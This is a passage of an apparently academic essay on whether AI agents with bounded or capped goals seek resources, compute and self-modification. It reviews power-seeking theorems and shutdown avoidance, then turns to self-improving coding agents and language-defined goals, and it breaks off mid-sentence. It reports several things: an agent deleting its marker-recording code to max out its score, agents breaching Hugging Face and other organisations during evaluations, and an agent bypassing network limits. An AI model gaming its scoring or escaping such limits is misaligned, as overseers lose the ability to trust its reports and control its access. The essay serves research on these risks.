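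A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources the agent uses and yields something extra. For example, the arm might take a hook from the table, use it to pull a battery out of the cupboard, and end up with both. If it doesn't need the hook, the battery is a "free lunch". Benson-Tilsen and Soares also give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter, because it requires every step to return at least the resources that went into it.

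Their lemma starts with a strategy that gains nothing from the cupboard. If the arm isn't using the hook elsewhere at the time, it can add the cheap lunch to this strategy and get the same utility. The arm never has fewer resources than before, so it can still do everything it planned to do on the table, and its utility doesn't depend on the cupboard. So if leaving the cupboard alone is optimal, so is a strategy that takes the battery. This makes it hard to rule out that the arm will take the battery, but doesn't give the arm a reason to take it.

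The arm has a reason to take the battery if doing so improves its result on the table. Let $u$ be the best result it can get there without taking anything from the cupboard. If the cheap lunch supplies the resources for a strategy that beats $u$, every optimal strategy takes something from the cupboard. Suppose the arm scores a point for each of ten blocks it puts in place, and has enough charge to move only eight without the battery. Then $u=8$, the battery would raise the score to 10, and every optimal strategy takes it. If the arm already has enough charge for all ten blocks, then $u=10$ and no strategy can beat it.

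An engineer could add a penalty for disturbing the cupboard. Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend their theorem to this case. If the state of the cupboard can change the arm's utility by at most $\Delta u$, every optimal strategy still takes something from the cupboard whenever the resulting gain in utility from the table is greater than $\Delta u$. The battery adds two points to the arm's utility, so a one-point penalty would not protect the cupboard, but a three-point penalty would.

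A toy world called the Bit Universe illustrates the model. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If one region has a weight of zero, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits or all but one, as long as the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits.

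Utility in this universe is already bounded, because it has a finite number of bits to set to 1. The agent burns the ignored region for energy because many bits elsewhere are still 0. Suppose the ignored region has 100 bits and all the other regions together contain only seven 0s. The agent then needs seven units of energy, so every optimal strategy burns at least seven bits of the ignored region. Burning the other 93 neither raises nor lowers its utility, so burning all 100 is also optimal.

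Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that intelligent rational agents will tend to seize all available resources. For an agent with a bounded goal, their theorems support this claim only until the agent has enough resources to get the best possible result, after which taking more is just as good as stopping.

The model also leaves out most of what would make an agent stop acquiring resources. The agent can work out the consequences of every strategy. Gathering resources carries no risk, and the time it takes doesn't affect the agent's utility. Regions affect each other only through the agent's resources. The agent is not part of any region, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares say makes it awkward to model self-preservation or gains in intelligence. They suggest representing compute crudely, by letting an agent act more often once it holds certain resources. They also say the theorems are not mathematically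 difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

### Power as an average over goals

Benson-Tilsen and Soares start with an agent that has a particular goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask instead how useful it is to be in a given state when the goal could be almost anything. In their setting, the agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function $R$ assigns a reward to each state. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the total discounted reward that a perfect agent would collect from state $s$ onwards. For a probability distribution $D$ over reward functions, they define the power of the state as

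$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step. The result is the reward the agent could expect across the goals in $D$.

Suppose every state gets a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state can expect 0.5 per step. If it can choose between two states and remain in the better one, it can expect 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. Nine states give 0.9 and ten give about 0.91. Each additional state raises the expected reward, but by less than the one before. Turner and colleagues prove that power can't exceed the average of the highest reward available under each goal.

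When $D$ contains only the goals in a bounded goal space, power can reach its maximum with a limited set of tools. Suppose the goals are the 225 block placements that were enough to master the robot arm's table, all equally likely, with a reward of 1 for every step the block is on its target. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, placement time hardly matters, and power is roughly the share of placements the arm can achieve. An arm that can reach 180 of them has a power of about 0.8. A longer gripper that reaches all 225 raises this to about 1. After that, a forklift or a key to the next room adds nothing. The key would add power if $D$ included goals about the next room.

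Turner and colleagues make the same point with an extreme case. If the only goal in $D$ is to be in the shut-down state, then being shut down gives the agent maximal power.

To make claims that don't depend on a particular distribution over reward functions, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of swapping its rewards between states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if it holds for at least half of these rearrangements, leaving ties aside. Suppose a corridor leads left to one room, or right to a junction with two rooms, and the agent can't come back. If a single reward of 1 is equally likely to be in any of the three rooms, going right is optimal in two cases out of three. They prove more generally that if one action leaves open a copy of all the options that another does, the first action is optimal for most reward functions.

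This kind of count includes goals that an agent with a bounded goal space can't have. If every goal of the robot arm concerns a block in the left-hand room, going left is always optimal, however many rooms lie to the right. Rearranging the rewards produces goals about the rooms on the right, but the arm never samples them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good reward functions.

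*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves that agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid being shut down, since shutdown is one state that rules out all the others. It only conjectures that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when $\gamma$ is close to 1. It also describes an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

### Gathering resources before the goal is set

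A resource's average usefulness across goals matters to an agent only if the same resource has to serve several possible goals. Suppose a robot arm can pick one tool per episode and faces four equally likely kinds of goal. A hook always works for pulling a block and never for the other three, while a gripper works 80% of the time for all four. If the arm has to pick before it knows its goal, the hook gives an average success rate of 25% and the gripper gives 80%. If it already knows that it has to pull a block, the hook is better, with a success rate of 100% against the gripper's 80%.

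General-purpose resources are also worth having if the agent can carry them from one goal to the next. The Minecraft agent received one target after another in the same world for up to 30 minutes, so a pickaxe it made for one item could help it get the next. A robot arm that gets one goal per episode can't carry anything over, because everything is reset in between. So goal spaces of the same size can give agents more or less reason to acquire resources, depending on whether the agents learn their goals in advance and what they keep between goals. Even if an agent keeps its tools, a tool is useful only if it helps with some goal in the space.

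### Paperclips, certainty and settling for enough

Bostrom argues that an agent that has to make 32 paperclips could go on checking them forever, because it can never be quite sure that it didn't hallucinate them or falsely remember making them. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in his 2014 book, gives his name for the result, "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent turns most available resources into infrastructure to serve some goal.

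Suppose the agent starts with a 1% doubt that it has met its goal, and each check halves that doubt. After ten checks, the doubt is about 0.001%, and the eleventh check still has some value. A cap on the number of paperclips doesn't stop the agent from checking indefinitely, but any fixed penalty per check does, however small, because the value of the next check eventually falls below the penalty.

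The argument also requires the agent's goal to be about the paperclips themselves. A competence reward instead depends on a score, which the robot arm's goal-achievement function calculates from the camera's reading of the block's position. Once the function returns 1, the arm has its reward, and a second camera adds nothing unless the function uses it. The arm would have a reason to check further only if its motive concerned the block's actual position.

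An agent could instead be a satisficer, which stops looking for something better once its expected result is good enough. Armstrong (2011), in the LessWrong post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that such an agent might not stay a satisficer. His example is an agent that values every paperclip equally and is content with an expected total of nine, which it would reach by being 90% sure of having made ten. If this agent can rewrite itself, one easy way to reach its target without first finding a plan of its own is to become a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected total, so it can be expected to make at least as many paperclips as a satisficer would.

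A commenter on the post described a case where a satisficer would have to rewrite itself as a maximiser to meet its target. Sally is a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, and she is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine because they meet her target, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below the target. If she rewrites herself as a maximiser, she will hold out for ten, which raises her expected total to nine and meets the target.

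Sally's reason to rewrite herself depends on whether the cap applies to the expected number of paperclips or the actual number. Another commenter imagines a gamble with a $10^{-100}$ chance of producing $10^{101}$ paperclips, and otherwise none. The expected total is ten, so an agent that only needs an expected total of nine would accept it. An agent that values each outcome only up to nine paperclips would refuse, because the gamble is worth almost nothing to it. If Sally valued outcomes this way, her expected value would be 8.5 whether or not she rewrote herself, so she would have no reason to do it.

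A capped competence reward is of this second kind, since the cap applies to what the agent gets for each attempt. Armstrong replies in the comments that such an agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function. It doesn't need to become one, and whether it gathers resources depends on how much they would add to its capped reward. Armstrong's argument applies more directly to an agent told to stop when its expected success rate reaches 95%. This rule doesn't determine how the agent reaches 95%, and one way may be to acquire far more resources than it needs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that a satisficer could also meet its target by building a powerful agent to do the work.

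### How many units are worth having

Suppose an arm with $r$ units of some resource succeeds with probability $1-0.5^r$. Each extra unit halves its failure rate. A unit costs 0.01 points, a success earns one point, and the arm keeps its units from one attempt to the next. Over $n$ attempts, it can expect

$$n\,(1-0.5^r)-0.01\,r$$

points. Buying unit number $r$ adds $n\times0.5^r$ points, so it is worth buying as long as this is more than 0.01. With a single attempt, the sixth unit adds 0.0156 points and the seventh adds 0.0078, so the arm should buy six. With 1,000 attempts, it should buy 16.

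| Attempts | Units worth buying | Success rate | Total cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 98.4% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 9 | 99.8% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 13 | 99.99% | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 99.998% | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 26 | 99.999999% | 0.26 |

The number of units worth adding grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so doubling the attempts justifies just one more unit. The total available reward is a million times larger in the last row than in the first, but the marginal reward for each unit shrinks so quickly that only 20 more are worth adding.

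Deducting fewer points per unit has the same effect as adding attempts. If each unit deducted 0.00001 points instead of 0.01, a single attempt would justify 16 units. If units deducted nothing, the arm would always benefit from another one, because each would halve a failure rate that never reaches zero. If the arm instead needed only a fixed number of units to be certain of success, extra units that deducted nothing would neither help nor harm it.

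The slow growth also depends on the arm being able to reuse its units. If every attempt used them up, as with fuel, each of the 1,000 attempts would justify its own six, and the arm would need 6,000 in total. Growth would also be faster if the success rate were $1-\frac{1}{1+r}$, so that each unit reduced failures by less and less. A single attempt would then justify nine units and 1,000 attempts would justify 315, because the need would grow roughly with the square root of the number of attempts. The reward has the same cap in all of these cases, so the cap alone doesn't determine how much an agent would gain by acquiring resources.

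### From what would help to what an agent would do

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject often conflate. The first is that certain things, such as money, would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The third and strongest is that they would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments for instrumental convergence don't establish the third claim, which the case for catastrophic risk depends on.

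The worked example supports only the claim that six units would help the arm. To conclude that the arm would acquire them, we also have to assume that it can get them, has learned that they help, and has no reason not to take them. Thorstad points out that money would be useful for many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

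A defender of the thesis can reply that an arm trained only on a competence reward has no such aversion unless something else in its training provides it. The aversion also has to be strong enough. With Benson-Tilsen and Soares's penalty for disturbing the cupboard, the arm still takes the resources if their value exceeds the penalty.

Thorstad's objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues are also relevant to bounded goals. He imagines replacing the single shut-down state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. One possible conclusion is that most agents would go there and stay, so there would be an easy way to make them safe. The other is that an agent would see that all those states are much the same. But then the number of states it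 can reach is a poor guide to what it will do, which removes the support for the argument that agents avoid shutdown.

He also objects that an agent maximises the rewards it has, so what it would do if those rewards were rearranged tells us little about its behaviour. A bounded goal space strengthens this objection, because we know that most rearrangements of "put the red block on the marked square" are not goals the arm could have. Defenders can answer that the theorems are meant for cases where nobody knows the agent's goals. Tarsney also argues that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is natural to suppose the agent is no more likely to dislike power for its own sake than to like it. Both replies are weaker when an engineer has written down the goal space. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of actual AI agents will be anything like random.

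Gallow accepts that abilities are always useful if they have no drawbacks and help an agent achieve its ends, but thinks this is true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get a resource that widens its options in every direction.

Thorstad reports Gallow's further argument that even an agent that likes to keep its options open may have no reason to disempower people, because doing so could remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not come at the expense of another's. If a group of friends ordering a pizza would all go along with whatever anyone suggested, each of them has complete control over the toppings. Similarly, an arm that takes 16 batteries from a store of thousands leaves plenty for others, but an arm that uses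 six per attempt and makes a million attempts does not.

Tarsney also proves that there is no general way to rank all situations by power so that agents with random goals tend to choose the higher-ranked one. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes should choose the first situation, where it can rule out the tenth and guarantee success, because the second gives it only about a 92% chance. An agent that is happy with only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%.

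A robot arm with a loose tolerance resembles the agent that is easy to please. It has reason to prevent the few results it would count as failures, but little reason to control exactly where the block ends up. Tightening the tolerance makes the arm harder to please and could change which resources are worth having, even though it adds no new features of the world to the arm's goals.

Tarsney thinks the case for instrumental convergence is stronger if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Most agents would be tempted to seek such power unless they can already expect a very good result without it or seeking it has very large downsides. How tempted an agent with a capped reward would be depends on how often it currently fails.

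Suppose the arm with the halving failure rate has one attempt left and can take a gamble that either makes success certain or leaves it with nothing. With 16 units, it should accept only if the risk of losing everything is below about 0.0015%. With six units, the threshold rises to about 1.6%, and with one unit, which gives it only a 50% chance of success, it rises to 50%. The goal and maximum reward are the same in all three cases.

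## When compute and self-modification are within an agent's reach

The arm that gained from six units of a resource could simply buy them. Most agents have nowhere to buy anything, and even a useful resource that an agent could get may not change what it does. Four conditions have to hold:

- One of the agent's actions must bring the resource.
- The benefit must come while reward still counts, before the episode ends or discounting shrinks the reward to almost nothing.
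- The benefit must survive any reset between the action and the reward.
- The agent must know, or be able to learn, that the action leads to the benefit.

An agent has no incentive to acquire a resource such as compute if none of its actions can obtain it or if the benefit comes too late. If the only obstacle is that the agent hasn't learned to acquire it, the incentive exists but the agent doesn't act on it. An observer can't tell these cases apart from the agent's behavior alone.

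### An arm in a simulator

The simulated arm in CURIOUS can move its gripper and open or close it. None of these actions changes the processors that run the simulation or the files that store the policy. More compute would shorten the run but wouldn't improve the arm's movements, because a simulator of this kind normally doesn't advance until the policy has produced an action.

Compute matters much more during training, since faster processors run more episodes in a day. But nothing the Minecraft agent did in the game could have given it more processors to train on, and the changes training made to its weights don't count as self-modification.

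Suppose an engineer adds a button at the edge of the table that gives the arm's software more time to plan each movement. The arm can now get more compute, but none of its goals asks it to press a button, so at first it will press this one only by accident. If a press raises its success rate from 90% to 95%, it needs about 430 episodes with the button and 430 without to be reasonably confident of the difference. An arm that hits the button in one episode out of 100 would need about 43,000 episodes. If a press raised the success rate from 10% to 90%, a few presses would be enough. An arm close to saturation therefore has less to gain from the button and takes longer to find out that it works.

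### When an upgrade pays for itself

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step and can get an upgrade by spending 50 steps on it, during which it earns nothing. Afterwards it earns 1.2 points per step. In an episode of $T$ steps, it gets $T$ points without the upgrade and $1.2\,(T-50)$ points with it, so the upgrade pays if

$$1.2\,(T-50)>T,\quad\text{or}\quad T>300.$$

An agent that upgrades gets 180 points instead of 200 in a 200-step episode, and 420 instead of 400 in a 400-step episode.

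In an endless task, the discount factor $\gamma$ takes the place of the episode length. The agent's total is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ without the upgrade and $\gamma^{50}\times\frac{1.2}{1-\gamma}$ with it. The upgrade increases the total if $1.2\,\gamma^{50}>1$, which requires $\gamma$ to be above about 0.9964. At 0.99, upgrading would give the agent 73 points instead of 100. At 0.999, it would give the agent 1,141 instead of 1,000. An engineer might raise $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 to help an agent plan further ahead, and this would also give the agent a reason to upgrade.

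Both limits can apply at once. With $\gamma$ at 0.999, the upgrade pays only in episodes longer than about 346 steps.

When reward is capped, an agent needs a longer horizon for an upgrade to be worthwhile. Suppose the agent can earn at most 1 point per step and currently averages $p$. An upgrade would raise its average to 1, but takes 50 steps during which it earns nothing. The upgrade is worthwhile only if the task lasts $T>\frac{50}{1-p}$ steps or, in an endless task with discount factor $\gamma$, if $\gamma^{50}>p$.

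| Current average, out of 1 | Episode must be longer than | Discount factor must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.833 | 300 steps | 0.9964 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 steps | 0.9990 |
| 0.99 | 5,000 steps | 0.9998 |
| 0.999 | 50,000 steps | 0.99998 |

The top row is the original example on a different scale, because a rise from 0.833 to 1 is also 20%. An agent that already earns 99% of its maximum has no reason to acquire this upgrade in a 1,000-step episode, even though the upgrade would remove every remaining failure.

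Whether the upgrade is worthwhile also depends on whether it survives resets. If each reset removes it, the agent has to acquire it again in every episode, which always lowers its score when episodes last 100 steps. If the upgrade is permanent, the agent gets 60 points instead of 100 in the first episode and 120 instead of 100 in each later one, so it makes up the loss after two more episodes. But a training procedure that maximises each episode's total separately still discourages the upgrade, because acquiring it lowers the first episode's total by 40 points. A permanent upgrade is worth acquiring here only if the agent's objective counts reward across episodes.

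### A language model with a shell

Many language-model agents can run commands on a computer through a shell. Such an agent consists of a language model, whose weights usually stay fixed while it works, and a scaffold, the ordinary code around the model that holds its instructions, tools and working procedure. With a shell, the agent can start as many programs as the machine will run, and it can modify itself if it has permission to edit its scaffold.

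How much compute an agent can reach depends on the machine it runs on. In one experiment in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the starting agent had a shell that could install common software packages and run long commands in the background, but it had no internet access. It could use more of its own machine's processing power but couldn't rent more elsewhere.

An agent can benefit from an improvement within a single task. If it uses five commands to write a script that saves it 30 later, it gains even if the script disappears when the task ends. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. Larger rewrites may take several tasks to save more work than they require, but developers often run each task in a fresh container, an isolated environment that they discard afterwards.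 A better scaffold is then lost unless something outside the container saves it.

Learning is a much smaller obstacle for a language model than for the robot arm. The model's training text contains many descriptions of people speeding up a job by running parts of it in parallel or writing a better tool, so it can suggest these methods without having been rewarded for them. The arm would need hundreds of accidental presses to find out what its button does. A language model may also acquire compute even when a task is too short to make that worthwhile, because it is following a way of working familiar from its training text rather than calculating its reward.

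### What a testbed can reveal

Neither the CURIOUS arm nor the Minecraft agent had any way to acquire compute, so neither would have acquired it whatever its reward. These results are therefore no evidence about whether a competence reward would motivate an agent to acquire compute.

An informative test needs an action that gives an agent more compute and uses a known number of steps. With the 50-step upgrade, researchers could train one group of agents in 200-step episodes and another in 400-step episodes. If only the second group took the upgrade, its agents would be responding to the incentive. If neither group took it, the researchers could give it to some agents without using any of their steps. If those agents' reward rose, that would show that the upgrade was worth having and that the others had failed to learn this. If both groups took it, something other than the reward would have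 to explain why the agents in the short episodes did so.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang, Hu and colleagues let an agent modify itself. The name comes from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are not possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues instead tested each change on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks that a computer marks as passed or failed.

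A run starts with a single coding agent, made up of a frozen language model and a simple scaffold with a shell and a file editor. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. A rule picks a parent from an archive of all the agents so far that can still edit code.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
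4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it does well enough, more.
5. If the child's code runs and it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks in a sample of SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves an editor that could change part of a file instead of overwriting all of it. They had also begun to attempt a task several times and use a second model call to choose the best attempt.

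Extra attempts use more compute, but the benchmark score counts only solved tasks, so selection favoured agents that used more compute whenever this helped them solve more tasks. Zhang and colleagues set a strict time limit on each run, though.

Zhang and colleagues set the objective by choosing the benchmarks and writing the rule for picking parents, and the agents couldn't modify either. A prompt told the agents to improve themselves, so their rewriting is evidence that language-model agents can improve their own scaffolds, but not that a reward would lead them to do so unprompted. The system also provided all four conditions from the start of this section. The agents could edit their code, the archive preserved the results, the run lasted long enough for the agents to benefit from improvements, and o1 identified changes that might help.

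Self-modification accounts for only part of the rise. When the original agent made all the changes, so that improvements didn't carry over to the agent making them, the best SWE-bench score was 39.0%, a gain of 19 points compared with 30 for the full system. Without the archive, when each new agent replaced the last, the best score was 23.0%. The archive let the system keep agents that were temporarily worse. On the way to the best agent, the score twice fell below the parent's before rising again, much as an agent that buys an upgrade loses reward at first.

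Leaked answers could have inflated these results, because o1 saw the benchmark's private tests when it proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues checked the changes by hand and found no sign that agents had written answers into their code. The improvements also helped with other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used in the run, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

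### The same design in 2026

Later systems changed how agents learn from earlier attempts. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let two parent agents at a time share records of their successes and failures. Their best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a baseline built like the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both systems switched to a stronger language model for the last third of the run, so the rise from the starting score partly reflects the new model. The gap between the two systems is better evidence that sharing helps.

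Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, gave each agent two records to compare before it edited itself. The records could cover its own attempts at two different tasks, or its attempt and another agent's at the same task. With a fairly small language model, the score on 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2%.

The original system could not change the procedure that produced its improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put that procedure into the code that agents could edit. Their agents built themselves a memory that lasted between iterations and a tool for tracking which changes had worked. These additions solve no tasks themselves and help only if later versions use them. Each agent was told how many iterations remained, which it would need to know to judge whether such additions had time to be useful.

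| System | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, sample | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Polyglot, full | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| *Hyperagents* | Polyglot, full | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Weng and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 71.0% |
| Weng and colleagues | Polyglot | 38.2% | 88.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
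| Liu and colleagues | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |

The systems used different language models and task samples, so the table can't rank them.

The rule for picking parents also determines the system's time horizon. If it considers only an agent's own score, a change that makes future improvements easier gets no credit until those improvements appear. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as a response to this mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for improving itself. When choosing which agent to modify next, the machine counts each agent's successes and failures together with those of its descendants, which has a similar effect to lengthening the episode in the upgrade example.

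### What happens near a perfect score

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working children has a chance of becoming a parent in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

An agent whose score rises from 20% to 50% becomes about ten times as likely to be picked for modification. A rise from 90% to 99% increases its chances by only about 1%, while having a first child halves them. An agent with a perfect score stays in the archive but can no longer be picked, and the system goes on modifying agents that still fail some tasks.

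Each self-edit in the system built by Liu and colleagues starts from a task that an agent has failed. If there is no failure to use, the system skips the edit and tests an agent on another task. A further improvement of one or two percentage points would also be hard to detect, because a score of 93% on 60 tasks has a margin of error of about six or seven points from chance alone.

An agent that scores near 100% on a benchmark has little reward left to earn there, but it may still have a lot to learn. The agent that reached 93.2% on Polyglot solved only 26.7% of a sample of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, up from 16.7% for the original agent.

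*Hyperagents* names the fixed set of tasks as one of the limits on unbounded improvement, and suggests generating new tasks as agents improve. It also says its results don't yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Another limit is the language model, which stayed frozen in all these experiments. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting an agent rewrite its own training script to update the model, but left this out partly because it takes so much compute. An agent that could do this would have a much stronger reason to acquire compute than one that can only edit its scaffold.

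An agent can also reach the maximum by changing how its score is measured. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had never run. The scoring relied on markers in the agents' records, and the maximum score was 2.0. One agent scored 1.67 with real improvements. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change the markers. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which means optimising the measurable score without solving the underlying problem. They hid the scoring code from the agents because hacking was more frequent when agents could see it.

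### When agents take more than they were given

Most of these experiments ran in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. They left an agent's own code within reach while keeping outside compute out of it. Several incidents in 2026 involved agents that got past such limits while working on narrow tasks:

- METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.
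- Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.
- An agent in an OpenAI training run got round a network restriction and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the company's account in Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

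The outside chatbot is the clearest case of an agent getting compute it had not been given, because someone else's processors computed every answer. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The break-in therefore looks like an instrumental goal serving a narrow task, but METR's conclusion doesn't settle whether the agents would seek such access when no score depended on it.

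## What changes when goals are stated in language

In the 2026 incidents, getting past a limit was a means to another goal, such as a score in an evaluation. If an agent's goals are sentences, acquiring compute could itself be the goal, because "obtain more compute" can be stated as a goal just as "lift the red block" can. This could let the agent escape a bounded goal space, depending on where it gets its sentences, what scores them and what the agent can do.

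For the robot arm, a target position specifies only where one block should be, while a sentence can specify a kind of thing ("any red block"), a relation ("left of the cup") or an order of events. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of bringing an onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher. A photograph of the finished kitchen couldn't show whether an agent had done this, because the dishwasher looks the same either way.

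A goal stated in language can leave out things the agent can't control, such as the colour of the sky, which make some image goals impossible to reach. It can also describe something that has never happened, so the agent can aim beyond the convex hull of the goals it has already met.

### Many sentences about the same few things

Suppose the robot arm's vocabulary has two verbs, "push" and "lift", three colours and four objects. These words can form 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 goals, such as "lift the red cup". If the arm can also be given five of these goals joined by "then", there are 24⁵ sequences, or about eight million. All of them still involve only pushing and lifting the same four objects. XLand similarly gets its billions of goals by combining five predicates.

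Adding the noun "battery" gives the arm only six more simple goals, but one of them might concern its own power supply. The number of combinations is therefore a poor measure of scope. The eight million long sentences add only the order of events, so the goal-achievement function has to check the whole episode instead of its last state.

Goals stated in long sentences are also harder to achieve. If the arm gets each step right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a five-step goal 77% of the time and a 20-step goal 36% of the time. To complete 95% of 20-step goals, it would have to get each step right 99.7% of the time. An arm that has almost saturated its reward on single steps therefore has a lot left to gain on long sequences. If sentences can be any length, no per-step success rate below 100% is enough for all of them. In practice, the length of the episode sets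 a limit, because an agent that gets 25 actions can't complete a goal that needs 26.

### IMAGINE and the word-swapping rule

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMAGINE, an early agent that invents goals by recombining sentences. A language model can now replace most of its parts, so it is mainly of historical interest, but because the parts are separate, it is easy to see what each one contributes.

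IMAGINE controls a hand in Playground, a flat simulated world. Each scene has three objects, drawn from 32 types such as dogs, cactuses, sofas and water. The hand can move and grasp objects. Animals grow if the hand brings them food or water, and plants grow only with water. A simple grammar describes 256 achievable goals. The agent learns language from a "social partner", a hand-written program that plays the part of a parent.

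1. The agent picks a goal. The partner sets out the objects that the goal requires and adds random ones.
2. The agent acts, and the partner describes the result in sentences such as "you grasp red door". The agent drops the "you" and adds "grasp red door" to its list of goals.
3. The agent trains a reward function to tell whether a sentence matches what happened. The partner's sentences are examples of success, and known sentences that the partner didn't use this time are examples of failure.
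4. A rule invents goals. If two known sentences differ in a single word, as "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" do, the rule treats those words as interchangeable. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree".
5. The policy practises known and invented goals equally often, and the learned reward function scores both.

The partner used only 192 of the 256 sentences, and Colas and colleagues kept the other 64 for testing. Averaged over ten runs, agents that invented goals succeeded on 76% of test attempts, compared with 51% for agents that practised only goals the partner had described. The rule for inventing goals produced 136 new sentences, of which 56 were in the test set, so it raised the number of achievable goals on the agent's list from 192 to 248. The other 80 included nonsense such as "go bottom top" and impossible goals such as "grow red lamp". When Colas and colleagues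 added more nonsense sentences, the advantage of inventing goals was no longer statistically significant.

The clearest gain was in growing plants, which the partner never mentioned. Before the agents began inventing goals, they treated plants like animals and brought them food as often as water. Once "grow green tree" became a goal, the reward function detected growth and gave a reward only when the agent had brought water, so the agents learned to bring water more often. An agent can learn a skill from a sentence it made up, as long as it can tell when the sentence is true.

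Goal invention also led to more exploration. For example, the agents brought water and food to furniture, even though furniture cannot grow. Colas and colleagues counted this as exploration and compared it to a child trying to feed a doll.

The rule can't supply a new word, so IMAGINE's invented goals are limited to the partner's vocabulary. The remaining eight test goals all contained the word "flower", which the partner never used, so IMAGINE could not invent them. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) describes the sentences that IMAGINE learns as simplified and based on patterns, and concludes that the agent is not fully proficient in language.

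### A language model that proposes, describes and scores

LMA3, an agent that Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues built in 2023, uses an early version of ChatGPT in place of the simulated parent and the word-swapping rule, and also for scoring. Because the model learned from a vast amount of human text, its vocabulary is not limited to words that a partner has used.

The agent lives in CookingWorld, a kitchen described entirely in text, with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. It gets 25 actions per episode, and the kitchen is the same every time. The language model works at three points:

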